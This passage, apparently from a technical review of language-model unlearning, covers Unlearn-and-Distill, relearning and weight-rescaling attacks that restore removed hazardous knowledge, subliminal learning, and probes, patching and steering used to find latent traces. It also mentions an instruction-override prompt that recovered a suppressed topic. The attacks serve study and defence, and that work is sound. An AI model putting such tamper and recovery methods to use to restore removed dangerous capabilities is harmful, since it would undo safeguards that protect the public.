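Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α and that shrinking the weights without noise could also work. The two-weight model suggests why shrinking alone could be enough. With a = 0 and b = 5, one relearning step raised the model's output to 1.25. Shrinking both weights by 60 percent leaves a at 0 and reduces b to 2, and the same step then raises the output to only 0.2.

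An attacker could reverse that defence without any data by multiplying b by 2.5 before training. The output would still be zero, and relearning would be as fast as before. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tried a similar trick on the biology models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. They multiplied one set of weights by 8 and divided another by 8, which left the model's outputs unchanged. After 293 training updates, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3 percent of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5 percent without rescaling and 68.9 percent for a model trained on unfiltered data. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54 percent compared with 60 percent.

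Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how a model's weights are scaled, even when the model never saw the forbidden material. UNDO's repair stage changes the weights in more complicated ways than the two-weight model allows, so rescaling may not reverse its gains. Lee and colleagues shrank the weights slightly before some of their attacks on a larger model, and this was especially effective against RepNoise. They don't report trying to enlarge the weights.

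### A larger model and a smaller budget

The method was less successful in tests on a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions test hazardous knowledge. They tried to remove knowledge of biology in one set of runs and of cybersecurity in another.

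Suppression was harder with WMDP because its forget and retain texts differ in incidental ways as well as in subject, and the models could use those differences to reach a low training loss without losing the hazardous knowledge. The team therefore had another language model write questions and answers in a uniform style from both collections. They then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise, and attacked the resulting models with seven combinations of data, format and weight damage at various learning rates.

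UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether the teacher was produced with MaxEnt or RMU. But the UNDO models scored 4.88 percent lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Other methods offered a similar balance between general ability and resistance, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had with the small models.

Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the students too little. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the two trillion that Google had used, and without Google's original data they had to substitute a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations. In the small models, repairing the damage from α = 0.6 had taken about 35 percent of the original data for language and 20 percent for arithmetic. On Gemma, the same short repair left the following MMLU scores:

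| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing among MMLU's four options would also give 25 percent. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at this scale. If Gemma needed the same 35 percent as the small language model, the repair would take about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what the team used.

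### Is this data filtering by another name?

Fabien Roger, who with Deeb designed the test with left-out facts, questioned whether Unlearn-and-Distill differs much from data filtering. In his view, an RMU model behaves roughly as if it contained a classifier. When a text looks harmful, the model outputs noise, and otherwise it predicts what the original model would. A student that copies it learns nothing useful from the harmful texts, much as if someone had filtered them out. If he is right, a developer could train an explicit classifier on the same small set of labels and use it to choose which tokens the student learns from.

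Foote replied that the small differences between a suppressed model and the original on harmless text probably matter. In the Oslo example, a good suppression method would lower the probability of Oslo even in the sentence about Lyon, whereas a filter would leave the probabilities in that sentence unchanged. Roger doubted that RMU lowers the probability in such cases, but he was only about 60 percent confident. The team had not run the experiment that would settle the question.

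Lee answered that, in practice, developers can observe what a suppressed model does and keep adjusting it before spending compute on distillation, while they discover a filter's effects only after training a whole model. He also stressed that suppression needs few labels. Roger's reply seems right, since a classifier can learn from a small labelled sample and then label everything else automatically. The 0.01 percent figure is a large advantage over perfect filtering by hand, but a much smaller one over the automatic filtering that developers would actually use.

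How well automatic filtering works depends on whether it removes whole documents or individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering out medical knowledge during training with suppressing it afterwards using RMU. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering. The advantage of filtering also grew with model size. Roger's proposed classifier would work on individual tokens too, so it might do considerably better than a filter that discards whole documents.

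In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to make training robust to a filter's mistakes. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Texts labelled "forget" update only the reserved weights, texts labelled "retain" train the model with those weights set to zero, and unlabelled texts train all the weights. Deleting the reserved weights after training removes the subject. When some unwanted text was unlabelled, its effects still tended to collect in the reserved weights.

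In a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, restoring biology to its original level took 92 million tokens of biology text after the method was used, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million after strict filtering, and 85 million after a weaker filter. The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. Its main disadvantage compared with Unlearn-and-Distill is that developers must decide before training what they may want to remove.

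### How much damage is necessary?

Lee later drew the more pessimistic conclusion from the project that it may be impossible to make unlearning survive a determined attacker with little compute. He argued that a network doesn't store abilities in separate places, because training shapes weights that support many behaviours at once, so removing one ability for good means rebuilding much of that structure. He thinks robust unlearning requires enough damage to the weights, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it. For example, the RMU student in arithmetic relearned quickly even though all its weights were new.

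The evidence that damage is necessary is weaker. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights had moved further, but *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern in a language model. Across 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack, the attack reversed only the unlearning that happened after performance on other material had fallen by 0.1 percent. This suggests that general disruption is a sign of shallow unlearning. But "disruption" here means a loss of performance, which UNDO's students have time to recover, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to.

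*SHRED* (2026) is a more direct challenge, because it uses distillation without fresh or damaged weights. It lowers the scores of selected tokens in the model's own predictions, then trains the model on the result. After brief fine-tuning on the forget set, a measure of the removed knowledge rose by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model and 0.67 for an RMU model. *DUET* (2026) also distils from a teacher suppressed with little computation, using the original model with an added instruction to avoid the topic. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score on questions about Harry Potter from 4.5 to 37.6, but raised the distilled model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This test involved no further training, so it provides little evidence about relearning.

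Chen and colleagues' pruning method does not need distillation. At its most resistant setting, a pruned 1-billion-weight model scored 0.104 on the removed answers after relearning, close to the retrained model's score. However, its score for general usefulness before relearning was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model.

These methods need less compute, but no one has run Lee and colleagues' full relearning test on them, so they don't yet refute Lee's view. No other group appears to have reproduced UNDO's original relearning curves either, although *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (2026) includes UNDO as a baseline for models that several devices train together.

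## What does distillation-based unlearning do to hidden representations?

Lee and colleagues' distillation loss sets no target for the inner layers, so a student can match its teacher's outputs while computing quite different hidden representations. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) proved in *Erased, but Not Gone* that even perfect agreement with a retrained model's outputs doesn't guarantee the same representations.

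The difference matters once training resumes because a feature that has no effect on the output can still speed up relearning, as in the two-weight model.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, proved a general version. Take two models with identical outputs on a set of examples, and give each model one training step on one example, changing only the output weights. Repeat this separately for every example. The total squared disagreement that results, scaled for the size of the steps, is

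‖ΦᵣΦᵣᵀ − ΦᵤΦᵤᵀ‖²

Each row of Φᵣ is the retrained model's hidden representation of one example, and each row of Φᵤ is the unlearned model's. The entries of ΦΦᵀ are the dot products of every pair of representations. For example, if the retrained model represents a text as (1, 0) and the unlearned model represents it as (1, 3), the text's dot product with itself is 1 in the retrained model and 10 in the unlearned model. If both models have the same error on that text, a training step on it changes the unlearned model's output ten times as much. The proof holds the inner layers fixed, but real relearning also changes them.

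What happens to these representations in distillation depends largely on the student's starting weights.

### Starting from the trained weights

In the method that *UNDIAL* (2024) introduced, a model learns from an edited copy of its own predictions. The edit acts on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

adjusted logit = original logit − γ

It applies only to the token that the model should forget, and γ sets the strength of unlearning. Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent after rounding, and the model should forget the first. With γ = 4, the first logit falls to 1 and the probabilities become 11, 79 and 11 percent. The second token is still about seven times as likely as the third, so the target keeps the model's original relative probabilities among the other tokens.

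The student in *DUET* also starts as the trained model, and it matches the logits of only its prompted teacher's highest-scoring tokens.

Old features can easily persist under both methods, because the student starts with all of them and training may only disconnect them from the output. Training on retain data also tends to preserve any of these features that the retained tasks use.

### Starting from damaged weights

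UNDO's student starts with damaged weights, and in the main comparison the damage mostly just made them smaller. Multiplying every weight in a single linear layer by 0.4 shortens the hidden vectors without changing their directions. The effect across many layers is more complicated, but some old features could still survive in weakened form, and the repair stage could strengthen them again if they help the student match the teacher. Stronger noise would make this less likely because it would also change the vectors' directions.

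### Starting from random weights

A fresh student has no old features to preserve, but it could still build some that relate to the forget set.

The teacher's probabilities may contain the necessary information, as probably happened with the stories about trees. Retained tasks may also need the same features as forgotten ones. A student that learns addition needs some representation of digits and quantities, which would also help with multiplication. Such features are not evidence of failed unlearning, because a retrained model would have them too.

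This overlap can be large in image classifiers. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, retrained transformers without 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The retrained models still classified 86 to 94 percent of the excluded images correctly. However, they started from weights pretrained on a much larger image collection, which gave them an advantage.

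Retraining can also produce features that the original model never had. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts every label. A second pattern predicts the correct labels in the retain set but the wrong ones in the forget set, and its effects cancel over the full data. A model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A model trained without the forget set learns the second pattern, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This can happen even when the forget set is a tiny fraction of the data, though the example relies on giving the forget set's few records an unusually strong signal.

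A newly initialized student might lose the old features and still differ from a retrained model, because its teacher comes from the original model, whose predictions may reflect the shortcut.

### Subliminal learning

Lee's case for fresh students draws partly on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment. A teacher prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any reference to owls. A student that started as the same model also came to prefer owls after training on the numbers.

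In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model named cats as its favourite animal in 3.1 percent of answers before training, and in 91.1 percent after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats. After training on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the rate was 2.9 percent.

A smaller experiment isolated the role of the starting weights. It used networks for recognising handwritten digits, with some extra outputs that had no task. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognised 75 percent of real digits when both networks had started from the same weights, but 9.5 percent, about the rate of guessing, when they had started from different weights.

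A short calculation suggests why. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. Let J be the matrix recording how strongly each output on the distillation data responds to each weight. If the teacher has moved only a little, its outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of training on the squared error, with learning rate η, then changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The dot product of this change with d is

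dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the distillation data, and it moves the student in that direction unless the teacher's outputs on those data haven't changed. If the student started from different parameters than the teacher, the gap in outputs isn't Jd and the guarantee no longer holds.

This argument covers one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that, over many steps, gradient alignment is weak but lasts long enough for its effects to accumulate.

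Blank and colleagues traced the effect to hidden representations. They averaged the difference between a model's representations with and without the prompt to get a steering vector, a direction that shifts behaviour when added to them. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the transfer. The student learned a closely aligned direction, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the new behaviour. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why traits pass less readily between them.

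This may also be relevant to DUET, whose teacher and student are the same model with and without a prompt. The student might learn a direction that makes it avoid the topic without losing its knowledge of it. This is an inference from experiments on simple preferences, and Blank and colleagues found that a single direction doesn't approximate every prompt well.

### Transfer between different models

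Later experiments found exceptions to the rule about shared starting weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student named them in 57 to 80 percent. Abilities may transfer less easily. In *Beyond Owls*, training on text from a Qwen teacher skilled at counting letters improved a Qwen student's counting, but left a Nemotron student at 9.5 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

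In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison, mostly with Pythia models of 160 million weights. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students did so, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

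Those students trained on the teacher's numbers. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' method. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing starting weights gave no consistent advantage.

Much of this transfer seems to have come from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. In one version, where students matched only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss nearly eliminated transfer from a 160-million-weight model to a 410-million-weight one. The Oslo fact could reach a fresh student in the same way.

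All these language students had some pretraining, but those taken 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step pretraining run were the closest to a fresh student. They acquired almost no preference from fully trained teachers, while students from later in the run did acquire it. A fresh student might be similarly unreceptive at first, but it could become receptive as it trains because it keeps learning from the teacher throughout.

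Subliminal learning therefore gives only limited support to the claim that newly initialized students lose the teacher's latent traces. It explains how a trait can pass through unrelated data when teacher and student start from the same weights, but it doesn't show that different starting weights block every trait. The oracle-matching experiment doesn't show this either, because its English-only teacher had no trace of Korean to pass on. Students of suppressed teachers relearned slowly, which is better evidence, but the RMU model's student still relearned multiplication faster than the retrained model, so something that helped relearning had evidently reached its new weights.

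### Training on features directly

A developer could instead set a target for the hidden representations themselves. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, did this to make image classifiers forget a class. Their method finds the direction w that the classifier associates with the class and removes that component from each feature vector z:

z′ = z − ((w · z) / ‖w‖²) × w

For example, if z = (3, 4) and w = (0, 1), then z′ = (3, 0). In the distilled version, POUR-D, the student starts from the original network and trains on images of the forgotten class to minimize the squared distance between its features and z′. Unlike output distillation, this loss constrains the layer just before the classifier, but it sets no target for earlier layers.

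The theory behind POUR-D assumes that each class has its own direction, which tends to be true late in an image classifier's training. Nothing suggests that a language model represents all of Korean along one direction.

Matching hidden features could also be harmful if the teacher is a suppressed language model, because the teacher may still have forget-related features that its outputs don't show, and the student would copy them. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) observes that direct matching assumes the teacher's representations are the best possible targets. Training a fresh student only on outputs avoids this risk.

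### Measuring similarity

Researchers can't compare two models' hidden vectors number by number, because position 12 in one model may have nothing to do with position 12 in another. A common solution is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the linear version for language models:

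CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's representation of one text, and Y holds the other model's representations of the same texts. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from its entries. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating the representations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the result.

A value near 1 means the two models arrange the inputs in almost the same way, and a value near 0 means their arrangements have almost nothing in common.

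If each model produced only one number per text, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers. CKA can be high even when the representations differ slightly. Suppose one model's representations have a main component and a second, independent component with a tenth of the main component's variance, while the other model's have only the main component. Their CKA is 1 / √(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995.

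### Original, unlearned and retrained models

Most comparisons that include a retrained model use image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. Zhao and colleagues calculated CKA layer by layer for two kinds of vision transformer that had unlearned 3,000 images. Early layers remained very similar across the original, unlearned and retrained models, with larger differences in later layers. The unlearned model was not necessarily closer to the retrained one than the original was. This is less surprising given that the original and retrained models started from the same pretrained weights and shared most of their training data.

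Yong and colleagues tested removing a whole class, which should change a model more. They trained ten models without the class, using different random seeds, and measured how closely other models resembled them on images of that class. They also counted the epochs (passes over five images of the class) a model needed to regain 90 percent accuracy on it.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to relearn |
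|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | Not applicable |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | Not reached in 3 runs |

POUR-D, SCRUB, SSD and Amnesiac all removed the target class from the model's answers, but none made its hidden representations as similar to a retrained model's as those of a separately retrained model, which reached a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.800. POUR-D came closest, though still well short, and its model relearned the class much faster than the retrained models did. SCRUB left the model less similar to the retrained models than it was before unlearning.

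CKA alone doesn't predict relearning speed. Amnesiac had by far the lowest CKA in the table and never relearned the class. SCRUB relearned it quickly, but that speed is misleading because accuracy on the other classes fell to zero during relearning. A low CKA can mean that a model has lost the old features, gained strange new ones or suffered general damage.

Dolgova and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by measuring which of the retrained model's features were missing from the unlearned model and which of the unlearned model's features were extra. They removed 20 classes from a small vision transformer with eight methods, and none closely recovered the retrained features. On photographs of flowers, where 0 would mean that no retrained features were missing, the original model scored 0.049 and the unlearned models scored between 0.050 and 0.160. The worst of them also learned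 to classify the flowers with only 75 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the retrained model. For one method, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not, which suggests that the missing features caused much of the loss.

A model can also change its behaviour almost completely while its representations barely change. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) tested LLaVA, a language model that also processes images. After unlearning with harmful text alone, the success rate of harmful image prompts fell from 86 to 1 percent, but the representations of those images before and after unlearning had a CKA similarity of 0.95. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much the representations should have changed. The result agrees with Xu and colleagues' earlier finding that unlearning can leave most of a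 language model's early features intact.

### The missing test for distilled language models

Lee and colleagues measured UNDO's performance on retained tasks and resistance to relearning, but didn't test whether the unlearned model's hidden representations matched those of a retrained model. No later study appears to have examined the inner layers of a language model unlearned through distillation. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) describes the difference between students' features and those of independently trained models as underexplored even for distillation in general.

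The experiment would be practical with Lee and colleagues' small models. Researchers could train several English-only models with different seeds and measure how much their representations of Korean and English text vary at each layer. They could then check whether fresh students, UNDO students and suppressed models fall within that range. A student outside the range would differ detectably from a retrained model, but not necessarily because it had kept any Korean. Even within the range, a student could still hold traces too small for CKA to detect, such as any left by the letters.

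## How can one tell whether latent traces survive?

A latent trace is information about the forget data that remains in a model's weights or hidden representations but doesn't appear in its normal outputs. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved that a hidden representation can contain such information even when the output has none of it.

### Information that never reaches the output

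The proof concerns the last step of a language model's computation. The final layer produces a hidden representation R. A decoder, a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, converts R into logits, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Moving R one unit in a direction v changes the logits by Wv. If all entries of Wv are equal, the probabilities don't change. Reisizadeh and colleagues call v ε-insensitive if every entry of Wv lies within ε of some common value.

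Let S be the secret that unlearning should remove, such as the answer to a question. Let μ be the average position of R along v for a given value of S. The position also varies for unrelated reasons, and τ² is the variance of this noise, which the proof assumes is Gaussian. The theorem gives two bounds:

information about S in the hidden representation ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information about S in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

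"Information" here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Var(μ) is the variance of μ across possible secrets, and N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ is Gaussian. The lower bound depends on the layers before the decoder, while the upper bound shrinks with ε, which depends on the decoder. Training can therefore reduce the information in the output to zero without removing any from the hidden representation.

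Suppose R has two components, r₁ and r₂, and the vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2r₁ + 3r₂ and r₁ + 3r₂. Raising r₂ by 1 adds 3 to both logits, so ε is zero for that direction. R = (1, 4) gives logits of 14 and 13, and R = (1, −4) gives −10 and −11. In both cases the probabilities are 73 and 27 percent.

Suppose r₂ encodes a secret number, with a variance of 15 across secrets and a noise variance of 1. If μ is Gaussian, the hidden representation contains at least ½ log₂(16) = 2 bits of information about the secret, as much as the answer to a question with four equally likely options, while the output contains none. If the two tokens multiplied r₂ by 3.1 and 2.9 instead, ε would be 0.1, and the output could contain at most 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 nats, or about 0.22 bits.

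The theorem guarantees less for a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the training data included the letter writer's letters. A variable with only two values has an entropy power of zero, so the lower bound is also zero. The hidden representation could still reveal the secret, for instance if r₂ were near 4 for one answer and near −4 for the other.

The two bounds also measure slightly different things, because the bound on the output holds the prompt fixed and the bound on the hidden representation doesn't. Prompts often hint at their answers, so some of the information in the hidden representation may come from the prompt itself. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the prompt, although a model computes its hidden representations from the prompt. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on outputs alone, but only experiments can show how much information real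 unlearned models keep.

### Probes that write out the answer

A probe is a small model trained to read information from another model's hidden representations. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained one for each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe started as a copy of the unlearned model's decoder and learned to produce the correct answers to 80 percent of the forget questions. The researchers then tested it on the other 20 percent.

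MUSE-News, an unlearning benchmark based on BBC articles, includes a question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a particular party. The correct answer is 2005. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 2004 after unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid its original answers. A probe on layer 28 of the same model gave 2005.

Information often survived in the hidden representations after it had mostly disappeared from the outputs. Three of the five methods tested on MUSE-News reduced word-for-word recall of the removed articles almost to zero, but probes still recovered a significant amount of the wording at several layers. On TOFU, nearly all methods left more information in the hidden representations than in the outputs. On WMDP questions about hazardous biology, three methods had output scores near zero, but probes recovered substantial parts of the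 answers.

RMU did much worse in these tests than in earlier ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* had used linear probes that chose among the options of a multiple-choice question, and RMU had resisted them well. It also lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy to 31.2 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for NPO. Yet generative probes, which write out an answer, recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. A multiple-choice probe can fail because unlearning has scrambled the ranking of a few options at one position, even if the rest of the answer is still readable. Both kinds of probe are linear, so the important difference is what they have to predict.

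### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues then made probes part of the unlearning process. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), minimises

L = L_forget + α × L_retain − β × L_probe

where L_probe is the average loss of the best probes for several chosen layers. The minus sign rewards changes that make even a well-trained probe fail. The weights α and β set how much the retain set and the probes matter.

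On MUSE-News, the researchers put each model through 75 steps of relearning. Word-for-word recall then reached 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, and a score for factual knowledge reached 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with SAM. The PARS scores are about 35 and 10 percent lower than the SAM scores. The paper also gives reductions of 61 and 19 percent for this comparison, but its detailed results don't support those figures.

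On TOFU, PARS lowered a score for correct answers from 26.7 to 13.0, compared with 15.6 for the next best method. After relearning, the score rose to 20.4, the same as with plain NPO. A score for the worst leak among 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. PARS also pushed one membership score to −104.6, while the other methods' scores were between −6.3 and −3.1. An attacker might be able to use such an extreme value to identify which texts the developer removed.

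PARS gives a moderate improvement but takes two to three times as long to train. Low probe scores would also be weaker evidence that the traces are gone with PARS than with other methods, because a model trained to defeat one kind of probe may still contain traces that another kind can detect.

### Moving hidden representations between models

In activation patching, researchers replace some of one model's hidden representations with another's and observe how the output changes, without having to train a probe. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this method to score how thoroughly unlearning has changed a model's inner layers.

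The sentence "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul, South Korea" is about one of TOFU's fictional authors. The reference model, which learned this fact, gives the place name a high probability. At one layer, the researchers replace the representations from which the model predicts the place name with those of a retrained model, and the reference model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the log-probability of the place name drops, the retrained model's representations lack something the reference model uses to predict it.

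The researchers repeat this with the unlearned model and calculate

erasure at the layer = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the retrained model

Each layer's result is limited to between 0 and 1. The overall score leaves out layers where the retrained model causes a drop of 0.05 or less and averages the rest, giving more weight to layers with larger drops. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means unlearning removed as much as retraining would.

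In one example, unlearning had taught a model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, "historical fiction". At layer 11, the retrained model's representations caused a drop of 0.838 and the unlearned model's a drop of 0.088, so only about 10 percent of the knowledge was gone. The overall score was 0.209, compared with 0.801 from the logit lens, a simpler technique that applies the reference model's decoder directly to inner layers. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that unlearning had distorted the representations enough to make the decoder fail, but not enough to stop the reference model's later layers from using them.

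A 1-billion-parameter model trained without 10 percent of the forget set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. Another test compared 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, pairing one model from each group in every possible way. The model trained without the forget set had the higher score in 97 percent of pairs, compared with only 65 percent for a score based on CKA.

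The average can hide large differences between facts. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

Severe damage can also produce a score of 1, since broken representations lower the probability of the right answer too. Patching also requires the models to arrange their features in similar ways, which is a more serious problem for distillation. Each comparison in this study used models derived from the same pretrained Llama model. A fresh student develops its own arrangement, so its representations would probably disrupt the reference model whether or not it retained the knowledge. Activation patching in this form therefore can't show whether a fresh student has kept a trace.

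In restoration tests, researchers put part of the original model back into the unlearned one and check whether the knowledge returns. Lee, Kim and Jo describe a 2024 study in which Hong and colleagues restored parameters this way and found that fine-tuning had changed how strongly the final layers used certain stored vectors, but not the vectors themselves. This resembles the two-weight model, in which training set a to zero and left b unchanged.

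A successful restoration is hard to interpret because the restored part may itself contain the knowledge. Putting the same part into a retrained model would show how much knowledge it carries, provided the two models arrange their features similarly.

### The loss around a text

An outside auditor may have no access to a model's inner layers. For such cases, *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's loss on texts the auditor chooses.

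The auditor makes 15 variants of a text by giving each token a 30 percent chance of changing to one of the 20 tokens closest to it in meaning. The auditor then measures the model's loss on the original and the variants and summarises the results in 14 numbers, including the average, the spread and the steepest change. A classifier trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples uses these numbers to guess whether the text comes from the forget set, the retain set or neither.

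Variants of a text from the forget set tended to have unusually similar losses. For instance, variants of a removed letter might have losses of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, while variants of a letter the model had never seen might have losses ranging from 4 to 7. The loss on the original text alone was much less informative, because the losses of the three groups overlapped.

Across all the benchmarks, REMIND separated forget texts from the rest with a score of about 81, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best simpler method scored 64. When the auditor had only paraphrases of the texts, REMIND scored about 72. Its scores varied widely. They were nearly perfect for one unlearning method on WMDP, but between 54 and 60 for MUSE's collection of books and for a version of TOFU that removes 5 percent of the authors.

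Some of the high scores may reflect differences between the texts. WMDP has no comparable set of unseen texts, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set, which may differ in subject or format. They didn't run REMIND on a retrained model, which would have shown whether the classifier could separate the same texts without any unlearning.

Even a real difference wouldn't necessarily mean that the content survives. The flat surroundings seem to come from unlearning itself, so an auditor might detect that a developer had removed the letters but learn nothing about their contents. The removal would still fail the formal definition of data removal, because a retrained model would lack this pattern.

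### Scattered activations

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a model's knowledge of a subject without having it generate text. They took questions and answers about Harry Potter and made copies with invented names, such as "Alex Ryden" for the hero and "Crystal Academy" for Hogwarts. They then subtracted the hidden representation of each copy from that of its original, which cancels much of what they share, including sentence structure. The remaining vectors should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the books, and in scattered directions if it doesn't.

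To measure the scatter, the researchers divided the vectors into ten groups, averaged each group and scaled each average to length 1. Their fragmentation score is the mean squared distance between these averages. It is 0 when all of them point the same way and 2 when they are all at right angles to each other.

In a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the score was 0.41 for Harry Potter and 1.44 for TOFU's invented authors, whom the model had never encountered. As expected, the Harry Potter score was lower in all ten models tested, though only slightly in one Qwen model (1.12 versus 1.15).

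The team then used five methods to unlearn Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Shakespeare in three models. They tested whether they could recover the knowledge by several routes, with the following results for Harry Potter in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model:

| Unlearning method | Overlap with correct text | Fragmentation | Steering | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.594 | 0.423 | 0 |
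| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.534 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.000 | 0.551 | 0.720 | 0.4 |
| NPO | 0.112 | 0.566 | 0.930 | 1.0 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 0.178 | 0.552 | 0.945 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 0.063 | 0.595 | 0.896 | 1.0 |

Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden representations to recover an unlearned subject. A score above 0.5 means steering made correct words more frequent. In the optimised suffix attack, a search algorithm finds a string of tokens, which the researchers add to the end of a question. The score for this attack is the share of five questions on which it succeeded.

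Gradient ascent looks successful on every measure except fragmentation, where it scored slightly lower than the original model, which suggests the knowledge may still be organised in the same way. Direct preference optimisation also eliminated the overlap with the correct text, but steering and the optimised suffix both recovered something. The tests therefore give conflicting results even for models whose outputs look equally clean.

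A single low score can be misleading. Before any unlearning, the original model already had a suffix score of zero and an overlap of 0.062, which is below the 0.10 that Peleg and colleagues accept as a sign of forgetting.

Fragmentation also doesn't predict every attack in the same way. Across about 45 unlearned models, more fragmentation was associated with less recovery from examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51), but a related measure of spread was associated with more recovery through steering (+0.48). None of the measures reliably predicted membership inference.

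Lee, Kim and Jo found a similar disagreement between patching and membership tests. UNDIAL, in which a model learns from its own edited predictions, had the highest erasure score of the eight methods they tested, at 0.871. It scored only 0.091 on a combined membership measure, where 1 would match the retrained model.

### Tests that detect more than traces

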